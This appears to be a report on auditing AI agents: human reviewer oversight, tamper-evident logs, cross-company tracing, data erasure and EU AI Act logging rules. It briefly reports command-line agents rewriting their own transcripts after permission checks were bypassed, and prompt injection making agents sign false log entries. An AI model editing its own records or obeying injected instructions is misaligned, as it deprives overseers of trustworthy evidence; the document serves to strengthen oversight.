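Edits can provide similar evidence when the AI drafts a text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Researchers often measure such changes by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other. This measure is crude because a rewritten greeting can count for more than a corrected dose, so the log should keep both the AI's draft and the final text.

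### Why an approval rate says little

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and approves the other 980. Another reviewer rejects 20 at random without reading any. Both approve 98%, but the average number of errors the random reviewer catches is

20 × 20/1,000 = 0.4

and the chance of catching none at all is about two in three.

Anthropic's 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with careful users. If 3% of the commands had been dangerous, perfect reviewers would have approved the other 97%. The experiment with planted commands is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

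An auditor needs the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects and the share of right ones that the reviewer approves. The perfect reviewer scores 100% on both. The random reviewer scores 2% and 98%, and a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100% and 0%. But to calculate these rates, the auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong. With so few errors, an auditor who rechecked 100 of the random reviewer's approvals would expect to find only two mistakes.

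### Seeded errors

A company can get around this shortage by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. The ICO suggests a version of this called "mystery shopping". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit tests of reviewers' power, because a reviewer can be formally in charge but lack the time, evidence or authority to exercise judgment.

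The gate must block a planted action even if the reviewer approves it. The log must also mark the action as a test, in a field the reviewer can't see, or a later auditor will count it as a real error.

Auditors can also use the results to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers reject 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, and 40 recommendations that turn out to be wrong. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, there were about 40/0.8 = 50 real errors, and reviewers missed about ten. Twenty tests are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 56% to 94%, which gives a total of about 42 to 71 real errors.

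The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests whose danger depended on a chain of several steps, both with the plain log and with the organized screen. A company that planted only obviously wrong amounts would not learn how often its reviewers miss such requests.

Reviewers probably also catch more errors when errors are common. Half of the requests in that study were unsafe and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's were excessive, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and missed it far more often. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but people who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking, so a test with many planted errors may make reviewers seem more alert than they normally are.

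### The interaction-trace gap

Even a detailed log of the software's activity may not show how people and the system divided the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight rather than from a single wrong output. Logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors can miss these failures. The paper proposes recording six more things:

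- transfers of authority between people and the system
- the system's declared role and the role it plays in practice
- the points at which someone exercised oversight
- attempts to correct misunderstandings
- signs that the person and the system had the same understanding of the task
- who owned the final decision

In hiring, for example, a company may describe its AI as an adviser that ranks applicants. If recruiters interview the top five every time and never open another file, the system in practice decides who gets interviewed. Each log entry could be accurate and still not reveal this. An auditor would have to compare the system's declared role with the recruiters' behavior over many cases.

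Other work supports the claim that ordinary logs are incomplete in this way. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a method for labeling the steps in agent logs, had to put several kinds of customer reply under one label because the log often didn't show whether a customer was supplying information, choosing an option or authorizing a change. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that a booking log may record the purchase without showing whether the traveler saw the final fare.

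The case for the full schema is weaker. The paper illustrates it with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about fares. These examples can show that the fields are relevant, but not that they help auditors reach better verdicts. Some fields also require interpretation. Software can log who pressed "approve", but someone has to judge whether two parties understood each other.

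### Surveillance and blame

Records that show how a reviewer worked also let an employer monitor that reviewer. A manager could use data on when reviewers opened each item, what they edited and whether they caught planted errors to rank staff by speed or discipline someone for a slow afternoon. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions to people who don't need to see them. It calls for limits on what the logs are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, and for a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

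Approval records can also shift blame onto the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals in an eight-hour day, with at most 96 seconds for each. It calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Elish's term, because the reviewer absorbs responsibility for a failure without the power or information to prevent it. The book argues that routine approvals in these conditions are evidence that the oversight design failed, and that the organization remains accountable. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organization behind an agent and the agent's reviewer.

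In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because the phrase implies safety without establishing what the human can do.

Keeping fewer records would not necessarily protect reviewers. The line "approved by supervisor, 10:19" is enough to blame the supervisor but offers no defense. A record of what the screen showed, what evidence it omitted and how much work the supervisor had could show that nobody in that position would have caught the error. The greater danger is a selective record, in which a company logs its reviewers' speed and mistakes but not the conditions it gave them.

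Companies can reduce surveillance of reviewers by reporting the results of planted-error tests for a whole team and opening individual records only for disputed decisions. But a team average can hide one person who approves everything. The ICO expects organizations to be able to re-review or overturn the decisions of a single "rogue" reviewer, so they need to know which decisions that person made.

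## Keeping logs intact and joining them across organizations

An approval record can protect a supervisor from unfair blame only if nobody can secretly change it. A company's database administrators can usually edit any entry, and so can an intruder who steals one of their passwords. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues grade log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They found tamper-evident or signed records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

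### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions. It protects entries only while they stay in that store. Once someone exports the log to a file for an auditor, the auditor can't tell from the file alone whether it matches the original.

A hash chain makes the file itself checkable. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so the hash of record *i* is

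hᵢ = H(recordᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". With SHA-256, a standard function, the slightest change to a record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for preserving evidence of agent runs, Haber and Stornetta first linked hashes in this way to timestamp documents.

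Here are three records from the refund case, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes, which are much longer:

| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of $200 sent, attempt 1 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | No reply, result unknown | 7c1e | 42d9 |
| 3 | Refund of $200 sent, attempt 2 | 42d9 | e05b |

Suppose someone wants the retry to look justified and changes record 2 to "Payment refused". The auditor's program recomputes the hash of record 2 and gets 9a33 instead of 42d9. If the forger has also replaced the hash stored for record 2 with 9a33, the program finds the mismatch in record 3, which still contains 42d9.

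A careful forger would also update record 3, which would change that record's hash from e05b to, say, 1f70. Record 3 is the last record, so no later record contains the old hash, and the whole file is consistent again. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the file can rebuild the chain. Only an auditor who already knows that the original chain ended in e05b can detect the change.

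### Merkle trees, signatures and anchoring

To check one old record against the end of a chain, an auditor has to work through every record in between. A Merkle tree shortens the check. A program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that record 3 of 8 belongs to the tree, the shop supplies the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. With these hashes and record 3, the auditor can recompute the root without seeing any other customer's record.

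Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to such a proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for a log of 80 million events. It also describes Certificate Transparency, a set of public Merkle tree logs that record the certificates websites use to identify themselves. Another kind of proof in those logs shows that a longer version still contains the earlier one unchanged.

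A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The signer computes it from the record and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But the key's owner can sign a different version later, and so can a thief who copies the key. To limit the damage from theft, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log whose software derives a new key after each entry and destroys the old one. An intruder can then forge entries made after the break-in, but not earlier ones.

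Anchoring means giving the latest hash or root to someone outside the operator's control. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging tool by Brian Kuan and explains that this outside witness needs only the number of records and the latest hash. Without a witness, the operator could delete an embarrassing day's records and recompute the chain. Kuan intends to fund his work by selling a witness service, so he has an interest in this argument, but the three-record example shows it is sound. If the shop had given its insurer "3 records, e05b" at 10:21, the forged chain ending in 1f70 would fail the check.

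| Protection | What a successful check shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | The store did not allow changes or deletions | Whether someone replaced the store or altered an exported copy |
| Hash chain | The records fit together up to the last hash | Whether someone rebuilt the chain |
| Merkle tree | A record belongs to the set behind a given root | Whether this is the original root |
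| Signature | The holder of the key signed this text | Whether the holder also signed another version |
| Outside anchor | The records up to that point have not changed since | Whether someone rewrote anything before the anchor or after it |

### Missing events and false entries

None of these protections can prove that an entry was true when it was written. If a faulty approval program logs "supervisor approved $340" when the supervisor approved $200, the chain will preserve the error.

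Signatures and anchors also can't prove that the log contains every event. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the firm in March. In one history, the agent sent two emails, both approved. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and did not log it. The log has the same two entries, signatures and anchors in both histories. Any rule that reads only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

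Contradicting the claim that every email was approved takes less evidence than supporting it. One email without a logged approval is enough, provided that the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the firm needs evidence that would reveal any unlogged email, such as the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through.

Even a second log may not settle a case. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, the agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, while the gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, someone may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the account. The verdict on that email remains "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

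*Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, the software that runs the agent was the only writer of the log. To test how much readers can learn from a log with a single writer, it had language models and a panel of people read logs from five such programs on fourteen tasks. From the log alone, readers could name the fault in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. Zhao reports that in the same study, a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The chain missed them because it sealed the false record just as it would have sealed a true one.

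### Keeping the agent away from the log and the key

An operating system's kernel writes the audit trail for the programs it runs, so that those programs can't edit it. Agents often lack this separation. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents that store their transcripts in files their own tools can modify. Two of the three rewrote their transcripts when permission checks were bypassed. When a session resumed, all three loaded a forged record as if the user had written it. A forged entry can therefore mislead both a later auditor and the agent itself.

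For the same reason, a separate component should hold the signing key and build each log entry from the call it observes. An agent reads emails and web pages that may contain hidden instructions, and an attacker who uses them to control the agent could have it sign false entries. The signatures would be valid, but they would prove only that the attacker had access to the agent. A component that signs whatever text the agent submits gives no better protection than an agent with its own key. The separate component should also be able to add entries but not change them.

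*Notarized Agents* (2026) moves the signing key further away, to the service that receives the agent's request. The service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. In the refund case, the payment service would have issued two signed receipts for $200, and the shop could not have hidden or altered either one. This requires every service the agent uses to cooperate. The services also never learn about refused calls, held actions or the supervisor's reasons, so the shop would still need its own log.

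### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these protections in one system and measures what each adds. Every event has eight fields: the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, its effect, the sources the agent had used, the versions of the code, and any agent that delegated the task. The system leaves out the model's reasoning text because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the provider may forbid customers to log it.

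The recorder handles an event in four steps:

1. It converts the event to a fixed sequence of bytes, so that the same event always gives the same hash.
2. It stores the full content separately and puts the content's hash in a short record, which it links to the previous record.
3. After every 100 records, it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root M with the result R of the previous batch, so that R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}). If someone deletes a whole batch, the next one no longer fits.
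4. It publishes R_t, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions on simulated runs of 10,000 tool calls, adding one layer at a time. They altered the logs at ten positions and counted how often a verification program detected the changes. In the table, a fork means the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different parties.

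| Version | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With structured fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

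The chain failed to detect changes at one position in ten, the last record, because no later record contained its hash. The other detection rates for the chain and the trees apply to attacks that change a record but not the stored hashes. An attacker who also rebuilt the hashes would avoid detection in every version except the one with anchoring, which protects only batches already published.

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. The paper's summary describes the totals as what the system "adds". At the end of a batch, the recorder takes about 30 milliseconds to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction, which a company could do in the background. The pattern was similar for 38 events from real runs of a coding agent.

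Bindschaedler and colleagues used transactions on a test network to project that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of ten would raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95 but, at one event per second, would shorten the period in which recent records lack an anchor from 100 seconds to ten. These costs depend on fees that fluctuate.

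The structured fields also made searching much easier. A text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and a plain text log is a weak baseline.

A blockchain is justified in fewer situations than the rest of the design. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test it against signed digests or timestamping services, and they accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. Companies that have a contract with each other can name a timestamping service in it. A public blockchain is most useful to parties who did not agree on a neutral witness before their dispute began.

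The system is not designed to ensure that the log is complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, or someone suppresses an event before the recorder seals the batch, the log will still look intact. Special hardware could let outsiders check that an unmodified recorder was running, but the researchers leave this to future work. The blockchain holds only hashes, so if the company loses the stored content, the hashes can prove that a record existed but can't restore it. A company should also save the proposal before the action, in case the recorder crashes before it writes the full event.

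### Following a decision from company to company

Suppose the shop's agent asks an agent run by the carrier whether the parcel was damaged in transit. The carrier's agent sends the photograph to an image-analysis service run by a third company. That service mistakes a shadow for a crack, and the shop's log contains only "damage confirmed by carrier". Although each company logged its own part accurately, none can explain the mistake from its own log alone.

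To reconstruct such a delegation chain, an auditor needs an entry for every handoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also includes these entries among its minimum requirements. In Agent Flight Recorder, the receiving side logs who made the request, the hash of the corresponding entry in the requester's log, and the authority that came with the request. The hash also acts as a small anchor, because the shop can't later alter its request without contradicting the carrier's log. For handoffs between companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues add a signed token that states the limits of the delegated authority. An auditor can use the token to check that those limits never widened along the way, for example from permission to inspect a parcel to permission to refund the order.

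Agents don't always work in sequence. If three agents jointly produce a recommendation, the auditor has to reconstruct a network of contributions. Several companies may each hold part of the record, and Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how they could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all of it.

Shared identifiers make the matching entries easier to find. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, gives each request a trace ID and each operation within it a span ID. Programs usually pass the trace ID and the calling operation's span ID in a web request's header, so the next program can add its own operations to the same trace. The carrier could therefore search its log for the shop's trace ID and find the right inspection among thousands.

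Trace IDs were designed for finding faults, and they have weaknesses as evidence. A company may start a new trace for requests from outside, partly because it has no reason to trust an outsider's ID. It should then log both the incoming ID and its own. Anyone can copy a trace ID into an unrelated request, so a matching ID suggests that two entries belong together but doesn't show that anyone authorized anything.

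Clock errors can also make events appear out of order. In one of Zhao's examples, an authorization server logs a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs an email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. If the authorization server's clock ran five seconds fast, it would log the approval at 10:02:16, and the delivery would seem to come first. When two clocks can be wrong by up to e₁ and e₂ seconds, their timestamps establish the order of two events only if they differ by more than e₁ + e₂. For events closer together than that, the auditor needs a link between the records, such as the single-use approval code described earlier.

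When several organizations log parts of the same decision, the complete record lasts only as long as the shortest retention period among them. Suppose the shop keeps its logs for two years, the carrier for 90 days and the image service for 30. If the customer complains after four months, the auditor can read the request and the answer in the shop's log, but not how the image service reached that answer. Storing a hash of the missing record in the shop's log doesn't help, because nobody can reconstruct the record from it.

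The shop should therefore ask for the evidence when the action happens, ideally as a signed receipt with the input, the result and the model version. Its contracts should set minimum retention periods and require partners to suspend deletion when a dispute begins. A lost record has the same effect on a verdict as a missing field. Zhao describes an email whose approval log was lost in a storage migration. The verdict on the email is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate finding about record-keeping.

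### Recovering authorship when only the text survives

When people copy an agent's output into reports and emails, the log entries are left behind. If several agents wrote the text, an auditor may want to know which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which each agent marks its text as it writes. Each agent's secret key slightly shifts the probabilities from which the model chooses each token. The shift is too small to notice in a single word, but it adds up over a passage. An auditor who holds all the keys tests overlapping stretches of 64 tokens to see whose key fits best, and looks for the points where the best-fitting key changes.

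In tests with four to six agents in three arrangements, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Existing text-marking methods, adapted for comparison, reached about 74% to 84%. GPT-5 mini, given only the text, stayed below 33%.

In a harder test, the researchers tried to identify which agent was responsible for a failure. After they removed all names from the transcripts, analysis with the hidden marks identified the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on the procedure, compared with at most 4.2% without the marks. These percentages measure accuracy in assigning blame, not authorship. Even with all names intact, the same procedures were right only 33% to 54% of the time. A small model from 2024 did the analysis, and a stronger one might do better. But at 24.5% accuracy, an auditor who relied on the analysis would accuse the wrong agent in about three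 out of four cases.

The method also works only if every agent took part and somebody kept the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and the researchers did not test attackers who remove or forge them. Most importantly, knowing which agent wrote a sentence is a small part of an audit. The marks can't show which tools an agent called, whether a supervisor approved the refund, or whether the payment went through. The order of passages in the final text may also differ from the order in which the agents worked.

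A company that knows its text will be passed on could attach a visible proof instead. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a control layer for agents, issues a receipt as a QR code containing identifiers, a hash of the content and a code that depends on a secret key. In its tests, 94% of receipts were still readable after being sent through various channels. The receipt is easy to crop out, but a reader will know that it is missing.

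### Permanent logs and personal data

A log that nobody can alter conflicts with a customer's request to delete personal data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but offer no tested solution. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that stronger evidence usually means more personal data kept for longer, and advises companies to make only the important records tamper-evident.

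The simplest protection is to log less. To check whether the refund stayed within the supervisor's limit, an auditor needs the amount, the order number and the approval. The log can leave out the customer's address and medical explanation for wanting a quick refund. Automatic redaction helps but is easy to overestimate. The tool that Zorz describes searches for common formats of passwords and personal data, so it won't recognize a phrase like "my neighbor with the broken leg" as personal data.

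Access control limits who can read what remains. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. This works only with the company's cooperation, because anyone with the key for a whole batch can derive every event's key.

The usual way to allow deletion is to keep personal data in ordinary storage outside the chain and put only a commitment in the log. A commitment is a code that fixes the content without revealing it. When the customer asks for erasure, the company deletes the stored content, and the chain stays intact because the commitment hasn't changed. *aiAuthZ* does this by clearing the encrypted content and keeping the log's rows. Sharif's format uses a tombstone, a marker that shows where a deleted entry was. After the deletion, an auditor can still see that the agent sent something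 to this service at 10:19, but not what it sent.

A plain hash is a poor commitment when someone could guess the data. Suppose the log contains the hash of a refund amount between $0.01 and $1,000. There are only 100,000 possible amounts, so a laptop can hash them all almost instantly and find the match. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, which a single graphics card can try within seconds. Hashing several fields together helps only if the attacker doesn't already know most of them.

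The remedy is to add a long random value r before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ data)

The company stores r with the data and puts only c in the log. During an audit, the company reveals r and the data, and the auditor recomputes c. After the company deletes r and the data, an attacker would have to guess both, and a random 128-bit r has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

Companies can also erase encrypted data by destroying the key, provided nobody can recompute it. Agent Flight Recorder computes each event's key from a batch key, so deleting the event's key doesn't erase the event while the batch key exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention this, but their formula also computes the batch key from a master secret, so anyone with that secret can recompute it. Destroying the master secret would erase every event. Giving each event a random, independent key avoids the problem but requires storing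 many keys.

Even with a good commitment, the rest of the row remains, and the time, the tool's name and an account number may be enough to identify the customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that whether the remaining row satisfies data protection law depends on such details. Personal data should never go onto a public blockchain, because nobody can delete it there. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also keeps sensitive records off the chain.

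Erasure must also cover the memory entries that the agent derived from the deleted content, which the software can find through their lineage links. If the customer from the refund case asks the shop to erase the March email, the software can delete the summary. The June profile with the $500 note also contains information from other sources, so the shop should rebuild it without the email. Backups and partners' copies need separate requests.

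Once the note is erased, auditors can no longer rerun the agent with its original inputs to test whether the note affected the $340 recommendation. Before deleting anything, the shop should therefore check whether the data belongs to an open dispute or a law requires the shop to keep it.

### Volume, cost and sampling

The hashes and signatures take up little space compared with the text an agent reads. Suppose a task has 30 steps and each adds 5 kilobytes to the prompt. Storing the whole prompt at every step takes 5 + 10 + … + 150 kilobytes, or 2,325. Storing only the new text takes 150. The 30 records, at 512 bytes each, add about 15 kilobytes either way. For 100,000 tasks a day, storing only the new text would reduce the daily volume from about 234 gigabytes to under 17. The log must then also record anything the software removed from the prompt or shortened, or an auditor can't rebuild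 what the model read.

Companies often save more by sampling, which means keeping only a share of the traces. That works well for measuring average response times, but it loses rare events. Suppose an agent makes a million payments, five of them unauthorized, and the company keeps a random 1% of the records. The chance that the log contains none of the five is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

Even if the company keeps 10%, the chance of losing all five is 59%. Sampling also leaves gaps in the records of decisions that involve more than one company. If the shop and the carrier each keep 10% of their traces and choose them independently, both companies' records of a decision survive in only 1% of cases.

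Some monitoring tools wait until a task has finished and then keep every trace that contains an error. This preserves crashes and refused calls, but it can miss a task wrongly reported as successful or an unauthorized payment that went through, because neither produces an error.

An auditor also can't use a sampled log to show that something never happened, because the software may have discarded the record of it. It is safer for the company to record every payment, message, deletion, approval and refusal, and sample only harmless steps, such as repeated searches. To control costs, it can delete bulky content sooner than the short records that refer to it, and have people review a random selection of entries from a complete log.

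## What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets logging, record-retention and oversight duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its wording is general, and the technical standards meant to fill in the details are unfinished.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include scoring credit applications, filtering résumés and pricing some kinds of insurance. Annex I lists the EU product laws, such as those on medical devices.

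Refunds in an online shop are on neither list, so the Act's logging duties would not apply to the refund agent. They would apply if the shop used an agent to score customers' creditworthiness and decide who may pay in installments. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk", which is too broad. The article is more convincing about a possible exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision, though an agent that acts on its own results would have difficulty qualifying.

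The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. They were postponed partly because the technical standards were late.

The high-risk rules may not cover older systems. They apply to a hiring agent put into service before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, but this is unclear from the amended article. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

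The amended Act mentions agents only in a new annex that sorts AI systems into categories for the bodies that certify them. The annex lists "agentic AI" as an example of an emerging technology but sets no separate logging duty for it.

### What the logs must make possible

The main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of the Commission's online edition of the Act. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

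- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it after the sale
- helping the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to monitor its operation

Article 12 doesn't specify which fields most systems must log, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether a log is sufficient. Suppose the installment agent recommends refusing an applicant, an employee overrules it, and a faulty program sends the refusal anyway. The log contains only "application refused". Under Article 12, the provider could argue that counts of refusals are enough to monitor the system. A regulator could reply that a system that carries out overruled recommendations presents a risk, so the log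 should have recorded the override.

The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passing faces with a watchlist. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identities of the people who verified the result

The last item relates to a rule in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This item is the closest the Act comes to a record of authorization, but the minimum fields don't include what each person concluded, when they decided or what the deployer did next. A log with only these fields would not show that the police had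 stopped someone after one verifier rejected the match.

### Oversight, stopping and fail-safe plans

Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

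These requirements cover what the overseer can do but do not require the system to record it, so a provider could build an override button that works and leaves no trace in the log. The article also does not define a safe state, which is reasonable for a law that covers both medical devices and recruitment software. The provider has to decide what is safe for each system.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions. It sets no confidence threshold below which the system must stop. Robustness "may" be achieved through technical redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, so neither redundancy nor a backup or fail-safe plan is compulsory in itself.

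Article 15 comes close to covering agent memory. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. An agent that stores its own summaries and reads them later creates this kind of feedback loop, as happened with the note about a $500 refund limit. It is unclear whether storing notes counts as "learning" when the model itself doesn't change. Either way, the provider must limit the risk but doesn't have to keep a lineage for each entry.

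The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. This could help an auditor a great deal, for instance if the instructions state exactly what an entry marked "success" confirms.

### Six months of logs

Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period.

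Keeping logs for six months may not be enough to trace a memory entry. Suppose the installment agent stores a summary of a customer's email in January and relies on it in October. If the company deletes its January logs in July, it will no longer have a record of where the summary came from. A company could avoid this by keeping each entry's write record for as long as the entry exists. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" could support a duty to do so, but the Act doesn't state one.

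The restriction to logs under a company's control also matters when several companies take part in a decision. Article 26, as reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, covers logs that the high-risk system itself generates. A payment service or mail gateway that only receives the agent's requests would usually fall outside it, although an auditor needs its records for reconciliation.

### What the Act leaves out

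Article 12 doesn't prescribe a log format or require tamper evidence, memory lineage, or separate records of recommendation and action. Sharif's draft format requires a high-risk system to write an entry before it acts, which the article does not.

An unsigned log is still useful if it agrees with the payment service's own records. Help Net Security's article goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone can silently alter it and the company can't show otherwise. Its author is building a tool that signs agents' logs. Chained, externally signed receipts could still leave out approvals and overrides, although the article suggests that any system of such receipts would satisfy the intention of Article 12.

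General wording has an advantage, because a fixed list of fields written for credit-scoring software in 2024 would poorly suit an agent with hundreds of tools. But it also means a company can't be sure it has logged enough until a regulator or court examines the log. According to the same article, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for some smaller companies.

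### The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are developing a standard on AI system logging, which the European standards body CEN is adopting in parallel. CEN's draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), lists outputs and decisions as separate items a log can include. Outputs include recommendations and predictions. Decisions are choices or actions the system takes alone or with a person, such as approving a transaction.

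This separation is only partial. In the refund case, the recommended $340 would be an output, but the supervisor's approval of $200 and the two payments could all count as decisions. The list also has no separate item for the confirmed effect. It covers what logs "can" include, and in standards "can" means that something is possible, not required.

Other clauses would help an auditor more. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, reports that logs must capture failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalations and recovery steps. That would cover the timeout and the second request in the refund case if the software treated the timeout as an error. Human intervention also triggers logging.

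The draft also requires links between events, but only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Organizations must identify their integrity and confidentiality requirements but may choose the method. The draft lists the use of "stored or external data" as a possible source of log information. An organization could log memory retrieval under that heading, but the clause doesn't require a record of the chain of sources behind each entry.

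Its documentation requirements may prove to be the most useful part. The provider has to explain and justify which events it logs, how accurate the timestamps are, and what the system does if log storage fills up. An auditor who knows that the system was never designed to log approvals won't take a missing entry as evidence that nobody approved the action. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running. The first choice of fields will therefore often need correcting.

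### The European draft, prEN 18229-1

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) builds on the international standard and relates it to the AI Act. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

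An audit of a single decision needs more than this. The refund agent could be the approved version, used for its intended purpose, and still pay a customer twice. A log that meets the definition might not show who authorized the second payment.

The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event, so a provider could log a confirmation that never arrived or an approval request that nobody answered. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months.

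A different draft covers transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. A record of human approval falls between the subjects of the two drafts, so whoever designs one will have to read both and check that at least one covers it.

### Neither standard is ready to rely on

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. It is unclear whether ISO has published its standard since. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still lists it as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, has "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in its title but pairs it with a European final draft, and a year in a project title doesn't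 establish publication. The content may also have changed since the 2025 draft.

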